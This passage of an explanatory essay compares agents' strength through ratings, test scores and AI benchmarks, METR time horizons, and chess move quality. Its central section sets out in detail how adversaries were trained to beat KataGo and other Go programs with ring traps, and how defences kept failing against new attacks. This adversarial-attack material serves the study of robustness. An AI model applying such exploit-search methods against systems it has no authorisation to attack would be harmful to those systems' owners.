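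Berger thinks the newest engines would win more of these games if their developers tested them against weak opponents more often. Perfect play would not necessarily help, because when several moves all keep a position drawn, a perfect player has no reason to prefer the one most likely to confuse a human. A program that sets traps could therefore score better against people than a perfect player that doesn't.

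Nobody knows how far current chess or Go programs are from perfection. In Hex, which cannot end in a draw, that distance can be measured on small boards, up to 9×9, because an existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on them. Jones gave perfect play a rating of zero and placed about 2,800 saved versions of his own programs below it. Each version played 1,024 games against every other, half with each colour.

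Ratings first stayed flat near the level of random play, then rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in training computation, and then stopped at zero, the rating of perfect play, with no earlier sign that they were about to stop. A program at −500 on the rising part of the curve should reach perfect play with ten times the computation. Extending the line by another factor of ten gives +500, or a 95% chance of beating a perfect player, even though the best possible result against a perfect player is an even score.

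How far play can improve depends on the game. Each extra row and column of the Hex board added about 500 points to the gap between random and perfect play and multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven. A more complicated game leaves more room for one player to be far better than another. Noughts and crosses is so simple that an adult who knows how to draw can do so even against a superintelligent opponent.

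### More computation and more time

Jones's curves were regular enough that results on small boards predicted results on larger ones, and the predictions improved as he included more board sizes. This is good evidence for extrapolating within one family of programs and one game, but it does not show how many of those points would carry over to opponents of another kind.

Computation can go into training or into thinking during the game, and in Hex the two could replace each other. Ten times as much training allowed a program to keep its rating with about a fifteenth of the search per move, until it was hardly searching at all. The gain from extra computation differs a great deal between games and settings:

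| Program | What doubles | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Chess computers, SSDF in about 1995 | Processor speed | 70 points |
| Jones's Hex programs | Training computation | 150 points |
| KataGo, from 8 to 512 steps | Search per move | 240 points |
| Original KataGo, from 1,600 to 80,000 steps | Search per move (extrapolated) | 148 points |

The two KataGo figures come from different networks, but they suggest that the gain per doubling shrinks as the search gets longer. Applying the larger figure to the whole range from 1,600 to 80,000 steps would have added about 520 points to the estimated gap.

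A program's rating also depends on how it divides its time. Ruoss and colleagues tested Stockfish with 50 milliseconds for each legal move and with 1.5 seconds for the whole position. The total time is about the same because a typical position has around 30 legal moves. The first version was rated 2713 against other programs on Lichess, and the second was rated 2940.

Ratings from self-play are the least reliable guide to the effect of extra time. In Kominek's experiment, which matched Stockfish versions against their own slower copies, the ratings of versions 10 and 11 rose above 4000 with no sign of levelling off. Those of versions 12 to 15.1, which use neural networks to judge positions, levelled off at around 3600. Yet Kominek expects version 15.1 to beat version 10 easily at equal budgets. The newer versions had become good at drawing against faster copies of themselves, which kept the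 rating gaps small. He concluded that testers need many games between different versions, because otherwise the errors can "dwarf the error bar estimates".

Time limits affect both sides in a contest between a human and an engine. Laskos adds 100 to 150 points to an engine's human-scale rating for blitz, because short time limits weaken people more than engines. Wang and colleagues doubt that people improve as steadily with thinking time as Go programs do. A forecast therefore needs both a graph of the engine's rating against its thinking time and a measure of how the same person plays with one minute, one hour or one day per move, which would have to come from games by people.

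## Estimating strength from tests and from the quality of play

Two agents with no common opponent may still have answered the same questions. Exam boards use *item response theory* to compare pupils who sat different papers. It treats each answer as a contest between the test-taker and the question, which the test-taker wins by answering correctly.

In the simplest version, the *Rasch model*, the log-odds of a right answer equal the test-taker's ability minus the question's difficulty. This is the Bradley-Terry model with questions as half of the players. A common extension gives each question a *discrimination* as well, which Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, describe as how sharply the expected response changes with ability:

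P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

On a question with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, someone of ability 1 has a 73% chance of answering correctly and someone of ability −1 has a 27% chance. With discrimination 3, the chances are 95% and 5%, so an examiner can judge much more reliably from one answer which of the two gave it.

Suppose a pupil answers three questions with difficulties of −1, 0 and 2, all with discrimination 1, and gets the first two right. The best estimate of her ability is the value at which the expected number of right answers is also two. That value is 1.24, which gives her a 90%, 78% and 32% chance of answering the respective questions correctly. The standard error is about 1.4, so three questions give only a very rough estimate of her ability.

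If she had answered all three questions correctly, the best estimate of her ability would have been infinite, for the same reason as with an unbeaten chess player, and three wrong answers would have made it minus infinity. The best estimate of a question's difficulty is also minus infinity when everybody gets it right, because a lower difficulty always fits the answers better.

Shared questions can put groups that took different tests on the same scale. Suppose two schools set different exams with 20 questions in common. Pupils at the first school get 50% of those questions right and pupils at the second get 73%, which puts the second school's average about 1 unit higher. If Anna is 1.5 units above the first school's average and Ben is 0.8 units above the second's, Ben is about 0.3 units ahead of Anna.

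The comparison uses the 20 questions as anchors, so it assumes that each is equally hard at both schools. If Ben's teacher covered a topic that made four of them 1.5 units easier for his school, that alone would account for 0.3 units of the gap and erase Ben's lead.

AI models that appear in two sets of results can also be used to link them. Takayama and Shimizu did this with two public leaderboards' results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and found that estimated abilities shifted systematically with the testing procedure. They also point out that running the same model again reduces noise but doesn't add another test-taker, so question difficulties estimated from a few dozen models are much less certain than those estimated from thousands of pupils.

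### One scale for many AI benchmarks

Developers mostly report their models' scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Few benchmarks stay useful for long, because early models all score 0% on a hard one and recent models all score nearly 100% on an easy one.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, join benchmarks together by treating each one as a single question with partial credit:

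score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

They fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because a model needs several results to be a useful link. A small penalty on large values discouraged extreme estimates.

The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4, from March 2023, has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. The research group Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on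 a scale that puts GPT-5 at 150.

The statistical model fits well for benchmarks with many scores. The average R-squared, roughly the share of the variation in scores that the model explains, is 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. These figures come from scores used to fit the model, so they are weaker evidence than successful predictions of new scores would be. Ho and colleagues also suspect that their difficulty estimates are too high for the newest benchmarks, on which few AI models have yet done well.

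Some of the errors form a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted and some of Google's Gemini models did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, the reverse was true, probably because the companies train for different things. A ranking based on a single capability number can therefore be correct overall but wrong about which of two models would win a contest that consists mainly of coding.

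Even so, a single number summarizes a surprising amount of a model's performance across tests. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Rankings on benchmarks for different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed about as well as rankings on benchmarks for the same capability. If these capabilities were separate, benchmarks for the same one should agree more. BBQ-accuracy, labeled a bias benchmark, was probably mislabeled, since it ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks.

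This agreement is evidence for a single scale among language models. It is much weaker evidence for a scale that includes people, since similar agents tend to form orderly rankings anyway, as Cebra and Strang showed for games.

Anyone using published scores also needs to check which agent they describe. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 12,668 papers that tested language models and found that the median paper's models were 10.45 index points behind the best model available at the time. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. Among the 746 papers that stated their test date, the median gap was 3.5 points, so the size of the lag is uncertain, but the median still shows a lag. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A paper reporting that people outscore AI may have tested a model that the developer had already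 replaced.

### Time horizons and skilled humans

A capability of 2.65 means little to most people. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, instead describes a model by the length of the tasks it can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, the *50% time horizon*, which is the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

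The calculation has three steps:

1. Pay professionals to do each task, and average the times of those who succeed. For some tasks METR uses an expert's estimate instead.
2. Run the model on the same tasks several times and record how often it succeeds.
3. Fit a curve in which the log-odds of success fall by a fixed amount each time the human time doubles, and find where it crosses 50%.

If that fixed amount is 0.6 and the horizon is two hours, the model should complete 77% of half-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour ones. Its 80% horizon would be about 24 minutes. These times measure the difficulty of tasks, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can complete.

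In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about one hour in March 2025, and they estimate that it doubles every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled humans who tried them.

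Models have done poorly on some tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

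The 50% horizon accounts only for the model's success rate, so it doesn't compare the model with human professionals, who also fail. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore proposes measuring the longest task at which a model is still more reliable than METR's human testers. That measure doubled every 1.9 months over a period in which the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months. It is more relevant for predicting a contest, although it depends on how hard the testers tried before giving up.

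The exact number of hours may be unreliable because few long tasks have measured human times. In its earlier task set, METR had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more (METR, 2026). ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to see how errors in the human times would affect the results.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the horizons |
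|---|---|
| Allow for random error in the human times | Margins of error widen by 14% |
| Count the human attempts that failed | Horizons rise by 28% to 47% |
| Suppose the human testers were all unusually fast or slow | Horizons change by a factor of 2.3 either way |

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, so the trend is much more certain than any single model's horizon, unless METR's testers were systematically better on the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not check for that bias.

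Equal steps on the scale also don't mean equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) used item response theory to estimate the difficulty of 228 METR tasks from the results of 26 AI systems, then compared it with the time people take. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nobody yet knows whether difficulty keeps rising this steadily for tasks that take people weeks.

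Nguyen and Fithian also found that in 83% of sets of repeated runs on the same task, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with the 60% predicted for independent attempts. At its 50% horizon, a model can therefore nearly always complete some tasks and nearly always fail others. An opponent who can choose the task would choose one that the model nearly always fails.

A horizon on METR's tasks can also be a poor guide to work elsewhere. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimated 80% horizons on METR's scale with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. The METR-scale estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. But those estimates were converted from the Epoch index, so part of the difference could come from the conversion. Real projects also involve other people, unclear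 goals and years of background knowledge, whereas METR designs its tasks so that a newcomer can start from the written instructions.

### When a question is harder for one group

The comparison of Anna and Ben was valid only if the shared questions were equally hard at both schools. The general form of this condition is called *measurement invariance*. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the psychologist William Meredith's definition. A test is invariant between groups if people with the same underlying ability have the same chance of every possible result, whichever group they belong to.

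In an imaginary test, a person gets 40% of arithmetic questions and 90% of spatial puzzles right, while a program gets 99% and 30%. If the test has equal numbers of each, the person wins by 65% to 64.5%. If four fifths of it is arithmetic, the program wins by 85% to 50%. The examiner's choice of mix decides the winner, even though neither's abilities have changed. Ratings similarly depend on who plays whom when log-odds don't add up.

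When an exam is meant for people, test designers try out each question on the population they mean to test and remove those that work differently across groups. Sühr and colleagues object that developers then give the same exams to language models without repeating that work. A person who passes a bar exam probably also has skills it doesn't test directly, such as noticing that a client has left something out, because people who have the tested skills tend to have these too. The same may not be true of a model that passes.

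Some direct evidence comes from research on using models as stand-ins for people when trying out new tests. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) had a model answer a 14-item questionnaire in the role of many different people, then placed the answers on a scale fitted to real ones. Two items about scanning for malware were 1.8 log-odds units harder for the model, relative to the other items, than for people. On a yes-or-no question, a shift that large lowers a 50% chance to 14%. On the other twelve items, the model's answers were more predictable than human ones. Because the model was imitating people, the result is better evidence of how it expects people to answer than of its own skill.

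*Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews similar attempts. Models can often put questions in roughly the right order of difficulty for people but miss the actual levels. In one case, the typical error was 1.90 units on questions whose difficulties ran only from −2 to 2. In another, ten models underestimated the difficulty of a Brazilian national exam with 1,031 questions. The right order is enough to tell which of two questions is harder, but placing a person and a model on one scale also requires the right levels.

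*Do great minds think alike?* (Gor and colleagues, 2024), which Takayama and Shimizu cite, fitted one statistical model to the answers of 155 people and about 70 AI systems on thousands of quiz questions, allowing for several abilities instead of one. People did better when they had to work out what an indirect clue referred to, and the best AI systems did better when the question made clear which fact was needed. The 2024 systems are long out of date, and newer ones may have caught up with people on indirect clues. The method is still the right one, because it can reveal differences between the two groups' abilities that a single score would average away.

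Test scores can predict the result of a contest even when invariance fails. If a program solves 95% of the problems that a competition will use and the best human solves 60%, it hardly matters whether the two rely on the same mental trait. Invariance matters when the test differs from the contest, because the forecast then assumes that a given score implies the same contest performance for both sides.

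### Strength read from moves

In chess there is a way to stay closer to the contest, which is to judge the moves themselves. Kenneth Regan and Guy Haworth set out a method in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (2011). An engine, Rybka 3, evaluates the legal moves in each position and works out how many pawns each one gives away compared with the best. Two numbers then describe a player. *Sensitivity*, s, reflects how small a difference the player notices, with lower values being better, and *consistency*, c, reflects how reliably the player avoids large mistakes. If a move gives away d pawns,

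P(move) = P(best move)^(e^((d/s)^c))

Suppose a position has three moves: the best one, one 0.1 pawns worse and one 0.4 pawns worse. A player with s = 0.1 and c = 0.5 chooses them 65%, 31% and 4% of the time. With s = 0.05 and the same c, the percentages are 73%, 27% and about 0.5%.

Regan and Haworth fitted the parameters s and c to games between people whose ratings were close to the same round number, such as 2600 or 2700. This let them convert the quality of a player's moves into an ordinary rating. A few games contain hundreds of decisions, so the method can give some indication of a player's strength from very few results. It can also compare players from different decades, and Regan and Haworth found little sign that ratings had inflated since the 1970s.

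The conversion is less reliable outside the range of human players. It is close to a straight line and reaches zero error at a rating of about 3570, while some engine lists rate Stockfish 18 well above that. No player can make fewer than zero errors, so either the relationship stops being linear at high ratings or the two scales don't match. The judging engine, Rybka 3, also limits how much strength the method can measure, because when a stronger player finds a move that Rybka 3 underrates, the method counts it as a mistake.

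Playing good moves and winning are also different skills. A player who steers towards quiet positions will make few errors because those positions offer few chances to go wrong. One who sets difficult traps may lose a fraction of a pawn by the engine's count but gain far more when the opponent falls for them. In *Who is the Master?* (2017), Jean-Marc Alliot used a strong engine to analyse more than two million positions from 26,000 games by world champions, from Wilhelm Steinitz to Magnus Carlsen. He found no simple relation between how closely a champion's moves matched the engine's and the champion's results.

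Alliot therefore modelled the course of the game. For each champion in each year, he made a table of how often a move took the position from one evaluation to another, for instance from level to half a pawn worse. Alternating between White's table and Black's to get the chances for each move simulates a game between two players, which continues until one side is winning or the game is drawn. Linear algebra then gives the expected result, even if the two players never met.

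This method ranks the Carlsen of 2013 first, followed by the Vladimir Kramnik of 1999, the Bobby Fischer of 1971 and the Garry Kasparov of 2001. Carlsen would score about 54% against Fischer, which makes him only a slight favourite. For champions who did play each other, Alliot's predictions were at least as good as those from Elo ratings.

That is a real test, which most indirect methods never get, but it covers only champions whose careers overlapped, and they had read many of the same books. The tables also assume that a player errs equally often against every opponent, so they leave out the clashes of style that cause cycles. Part of Carlsen's accuracy comes from decades of chess knowledge that Fischer didn't have, so the 54% is an estimate for a contest in which each man has the knowledge of his own time. It doesn't apply to a contest in which Fischer first spends a year with a modern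 engine.

Something similar is possible for language models once their scores no longer separate them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a finding that nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks show signs of this. Its own experiment kept only questions that the three best earlier models had all answered correctly, and only the new models' correct answers to them. The new models' scores were therefore identical, so they could be compared only by the records of how they had reached their answers. A judging model compared these records in pairs, and its verdicts predicted the new models' ability on harder questions with about a fifth of the squared error of a forecast based only on the scores.

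The judge had the same limitation as Rybka 3. Judging methods based on models from late 2024 had been calibrated on an older way of solving problems, so they underestimated the first "reasoning" models of early 2025, which work through a problem at length before answering. Evidence from quality of play is therefore least reliable when the agent is stronger than the judge or works in a way the judge was not calibrated on, and claims of dominance are often about such agents.

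### From a score to a win probability

Suppose A answers 99% of a set of equally hard questions correctly and C answers 95%. If their errors are independent and a coin toss settles ties, A's chance of beating C depends on the format of the quiz.

| Contest | A's win probability |
|---|---|
| One question | 52% |
| Most right answers out of 100 | 96% |
| Sudden death: continue until only one of them gets a question right | 84% |

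Item response theory gives the win probability directly only for the sudden-death quiz. Under the Rasch model, the log-odds that A wins the quiz equal A's ability minus C's, however hard the questions are. Any other contest requires an extra assumption about how ability relates to the chance of winning.

One way to predict win rates from test scores is to set the log-odds of winning equal to the ability gap times a multiplier, and to estimate the multiplier from agents that have taken the test and played each other. If the higher-scoring of two programs one unit apart on a test wins 75% of their games, the multiplier is 1.10, and a gap of three units predicts 96%. The multiplier is close to zero for noughts and crosses between competent adults.

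Without that step, the size of an ability gap has no fixed meaning. GPT-5 is 1.05 units above GPT-4 on the scale that Ho and colleagues use. If those units were read as log-odds, GPT-5 would have a 74% chance of winning some unspecified contest. Ho and colleagues set the scale with WinoGrande. If they had used a benchmark twice as steep, the same data would give a gap of 2.1 units and an 89% chance.

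Alliot could avoid the multiplier because the rules of chess connect moves to results. Few other activities have such complete rules, so researchers usually have to estimate the multiplier from actual contests. An estimate from contests between programs applies to a program facing a person only if the same advantage on the test affects results against a person as much as it does against a program.

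## Opponents that search for a weakness

Ratings, test scores and move quality describe how an agent does when its opponents play their usual game. But an opponent can study a particular agent and look for a strategy that beats it.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors club has ten members, eight who always play scissors and two who always play paper. A newcomer who always plays rock beats the eight scissors players and goes to the top of the rating list, but anyone who notices the habit can win every time by playing paper.

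Paper is the *best response* to this newcomer, meaning the strategy with the highest win probability against them. An agent's *exploitability* is the best response's win probability against it minus the highest win probability any strategy can achieve against a perfect player. In this game that maximum is 50%, because a perfect player chooses each move a third of the time.

| Newcomer | Score against the club | Best response's score | Exploitability |
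|---|---|---|---|
| Always plays rock | 80% | 100% | 50 points |
| Plays rock half the time, paper and scissors a quarter each | 57.5% | 62.5% | 12.5 points |
| Plays each move a third of the time | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The newcomer with the best results against the club is also the easiest to exploit. A rating measures only average strength, not worst-case strength.

A can dominate C even if A is exploitable, because C may be unable to find the best response or carry it out. Whether A dominates depends on whether C can find a good enough strategy in the time available.

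Researchers can calculate exploitability exactly in small games, but Go has about 10^172 possible positions, which is too many for an exact calculation. For large games, they train an opponent, called an *adversary*, to beat one particular agent and count how often it wins. This win rate gives only a lower bound on exploitability because a better adversary might exist, so an agent could be highly exploitable even if the trained adversary rarely beats it.

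### The attack on KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program whose rating they had estimated to be far above any human's. KataGo learned by playing itself, while the adversary learned by playing a frozen copy of KataGo. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query that network about any position but had no access to its weights.

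The adversary began with random play and would have learned little from losing every game to the full KataGo program, so Wang and colleagues started it against early, weak versions. They moved it to a stronger version whenever it won often enough. Later they also increased KataGo's search, up to 131,072 steps per move.

A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row, and Wang and colleagues' first adversary got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind on points. This adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, but it stopped working once KataGo searched 32 steps per move. They then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. But another adversary learned to exploit the rule by setting up positions where KataGo should pass because any move loses stones.

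They then trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it found a much more serious weakness. Its results against the original, unpatched KataGo were:

| KataGo's search steps per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already stronger than any human at 512 steps, according to the earlier estimate. At ten million steps, it takes more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

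This adversary trained on about a million games, less than 2% of the number KataGo had played in training. Its training used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's, though a later estimate was 10%.

The adversary won 97.3% of its games against KataGo, which beats professionals. That win rate would normally mean the adversary was about 620 rating points stronger than KataGo. But when Wang and colleagues let the public play the adversary on a Go server for a month, ordinary amateurs beat it, and it ended up with a beginner's rank, around 17 kyu, after more than 2,300 games. A team member who was new to Go also beat it.

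The adversary was at some disadvantage against people because it still predicted their moves as if it were playing KataGo. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have helped much.

### How the trap works

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary first places a small group that looks lost. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring and captures it, which usually decides the game.

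KataGo could often have escaped easily. In one game the team analysed, it could have saved its ring at any time before move 189, with moves that a player with only a few months' experience might have found. During these games KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the capture.

More search helps, but it doesn't solve the problem. The team's Go expert picked ten positions in which KataGo had made a losing move after 1,600 steps of search. With 500,000 steps, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of them. But the adversary had learned to set deeper traps for versions of KataGo that search further. In five positions from the adversary's wins against the million-step version, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion steps.

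### Other programs and human attackers

The adversary did much worse against programs it had not trained against. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero, an open-source program, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. In these games it still predicted the replies KataGo would make, so its predictions were often wrong. Even these win rates are high for a player of beginner strength, who should almost never beat either program.

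A person who understood the trap did much better. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on the Go server, a version of KataGo set up by other people. That record puts Pelrine's win probability above about 68%. Pelrine even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would expect to beat anyone.

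Ring attacks also work on ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Golaxy and FineArt are closed-source, so attackers can't train against a private copy, but they can learn the attack on KataGo and adapt it.

Like KataGo, the copy of AlphaZero whose human rating was hard to estimate lost to a trained adversary. Wang and colleagues describe separate work by Timbers and others, in which the adversary won 65% of its games against this copy with 800 search steps per move.

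### Attempts to remove the weakness

In December 2022 KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions that contained rings. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version that searched only 32 steps per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved program. The retrained adversary used a slightly different ring and won 47% of 400 games when the program searched 4,096 steps per move.

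Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly:

- **Practice positions.** They attacked later versions of KataGo, which had trained on more of Wu's positions.
- **An arms race.** They trained KataGo against the adversary, then the adversary against the new KataGo, and so on for nine rounds. They then trained further adversaries that had not taken part.
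- **A different kind of network.** KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. Wu suspected that such a network learns a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new program with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

New adversaries beat all of these programs:

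| Defended program | Best reported attack at 4,096 steps | Best reported attack at 65,536 steps |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 35% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | 59% | 42% |
| Transformer program | Not listed | 78% |

The best adversary against the May 2024 version used 9% as much training computation as KataGo, and the best one after the arms race used 26%. The adversary that beat the transformer program used more training computation in total than the program did, because the program had received little training. Most of the adversary's total had gone into training the original adversary, from which it was developed.

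In February 2024 Wu added examples of the two latest attacks to KataGo's training, and both became much less effective. The win rate fell from 65% to 3% for a ring attack, and from 91% to zero for an attack that made KataGo give away two stones for no reason. A new adversary then won with a larger, longer ring. A person who has learned to defend against one ring can defend against them all, but KataGo's training didn't generalize in that way.

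The transformer result makes it unlikely that convolution causes the weakness. Tseng and colleagues built a small position in which Black was winning, but the transformer program put White's chance of winning at 79.9%. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. They suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays itself may never explore the positions it evaluates wrongly.

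The transformer program also became more vulnerable to the original adversary as training made it stronger. Weak players may sometimes be safer by accident. An early version of KataGo often escaped the trap because it made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do.

The defences did make attacks harder. A new adversary, trained with 5% of the computation used to train the program from the arms race, won 81% of games when that program searched 512 steps per move but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 version with one kind of ring, although a larger ring worked on the third attempt. With far more training of this kind, attacks on KataGo might become impractical to find.

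KataGo has since adopted a transformer. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, describes the 2026 network as significantly stronger and less likely to misread complicated fights. The attacks by Tseng and colleagues predate this network, and their own transformer was much weaker, so how well the new one handles rings is still an open question.

Newer search methods may find weaknesses with less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for situations that an agent handles badly and does so without training an adversary. However, such a situation matters in a contest only if an opponent can bring it about.

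### Why the rating gave no warning

Professionals and amateurs had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before they did. Large rings are rare in normal play, so they had almost no effect on KataGo's results. Another million ordinary games would have made its rating more precise without revealing the weaknesses.

A high rating therefore doesn't establish dominance over an opponent who prepares, however small its margin of error.

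Some strong agents may not have a weakness this severe. Go gives an attacker many options. The ring attack on KataGo worked only on boards of at least 12×12, and on very small boards KataGo may play almost perfectly, which leaves little to exploit. The six Go programs that lost to ring attacks also learned in similar ways, so they are closer to one independent example than to six.

### How much practice an attacker needs

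The best objection to using this case against claims of dominance is that the attackers had unusually good conditions. They played about a million games against a target that never changed, and they could consult its network whenever they liked. In a one-off contest, C may have no copy of A to practise against.

The adversary's progress shows how much the practice mattered. A GPU-day, the unit of computation used here, is one V100 chip running for a day.

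| Training so far | Result against patched KataGo at 4,096 steps |
|---|---|
| About 164 GPU-days | Almost no wins |
| 750 GPU-days | 65% |
| 1,206 GPU-days | 94% |

A team that had stopped after 164 GPU-days would have had little reason to think that KataGo was vulnerable at this level of search.

Repeated attempts also help human attackers. If an exploit works one time in 20, someone who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

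Practice on a similar agent can partly replace access to the real one, as it did for the people who beat closed-source Go programs. How well this works depends on how similar the two agents are. The Go programs shared a weakness because they had learned the game in much the same way, but an attacker can't count on an unfamiliar kind of agent to share the weaknesses of the one used for practice.

A target that learns would also be harder to beat, because once a program has seen an attack, it can usually learn to stop that particular attack with little compute. Over the nine rounds of the arms race, defence took 282 GPU-days and attack took 5,114, about 18 times as much.

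But the defender has to see the attack first. In the arms race, the advantage went to whichever side had trained last. Each new version of KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries if it had at least a little search, and the newest adversary could often beat all the earlier versions of KataGo. If only one game counts, an agent doesn't benefit from being able to learn from its first defeat. Tseng and colleagues suggest programs that update themselves while an attacker is still probing them, but leave that for future work.

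The objection shows that we can't infer from KataGo that people could beat any superhuman agent at the first attempt. But it doesn't justify inferring dominance from a high rating. If A is safe from C only because C can't practise against it, anyone who claims that A would dominate C should state that condition.

### Testing a claim of dominance

The claim "A would beat C even if C prepared" is too vague to test. KataGo would almost certainly beat a professional who had never heard of ring attacks, but Pelrine's results suggest that KataGo might have lost to the same professional if they had first spent some time studying the adversary's games. A usable claim has to specify at least three things.

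The claim should say whether C may prepare with hired experts or use a computer to search for exploits. Pelrine played without assistance but had learned the trap from computer-generated games. A rule against computer help during the contest would not have prevented that preparation. The claim should also say whether A may study C, since people have habits that a program can exploit.

C might prepare using an exact copy of A, a similar agent, records of A's games, or nothing. The claim should specify whether A stays fixed between C's practice and the contest. It should also specify A's thinking time, because some but not all exploits disappear when A searches further.

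Tseng and colleagues propose measuring an agent's robustness by the least computation needed to train an adversary that beats it at a chosen rate, as a percentage of the computation used to train the agent. For a 50% win rate, this percentage can't exceed 100, because an attacker could repeat the agent's own training and win half the games with the resulting agent. For the original KataGo at 4,096 steps per move, about 10% of its training computation was enough to train an adversary that won 97% of games. The minimum could be lower, since nobody can try every way of training an adversary.

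The test should include several searches that start from different points, because luck affects what each one finds. In the arms race, some adversaries got stuck on poor strategies when better ones existed. Testers should report the failed searches and how long each one ran. Even if A wins every game against the best adversary, the next adversary could find a weakness that this one missed.

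## Handicap matches as a measure of superiority

An unbeaten record in even games sets only a lower limit on the gap between two agents. An *odds match*, in which the stronger agent starts with fewer resources, can bring the score closer to 50%, where each game provides the most information about the gap. If a hundred games without draws split evenly, the gap under that handicap is known to within about 70 Elo points either way.

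Before ratings, chess players graded amateurs by the handicap they needed against a master. A "rook player" had an even game when the master started without a rook. The handicap directly measures how much material the master can give up against a particular opponent at a particular time limit. Converting it into rating points requires knowing how many points each piece is worth, and that number depends on the players.

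### What a knight is worth

The grandmaster Larry Kaufman has played many games against students after removing one of his knights. The essay *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, by titotal, quotes his estimates of the rating gap at which this handicap makes the game even.

| Stronger player | Weaker player | Value of a knight |
|---|---|---|
| 2400 | 1800 | 600 points |
| 1800 | 1400 | 400 points |
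| 1400 | 1100 | 300 points |
| 1100 | 900 | 200 points |

Kaufman thinks starting a knight ahead is worth perhaps 50 rating points between typical eight-year-olds, because children lose whole pieces by accident so often that the extra knight makes little difference. He puts it at around 1,000 points when the weaker player is about as strong as an international master.

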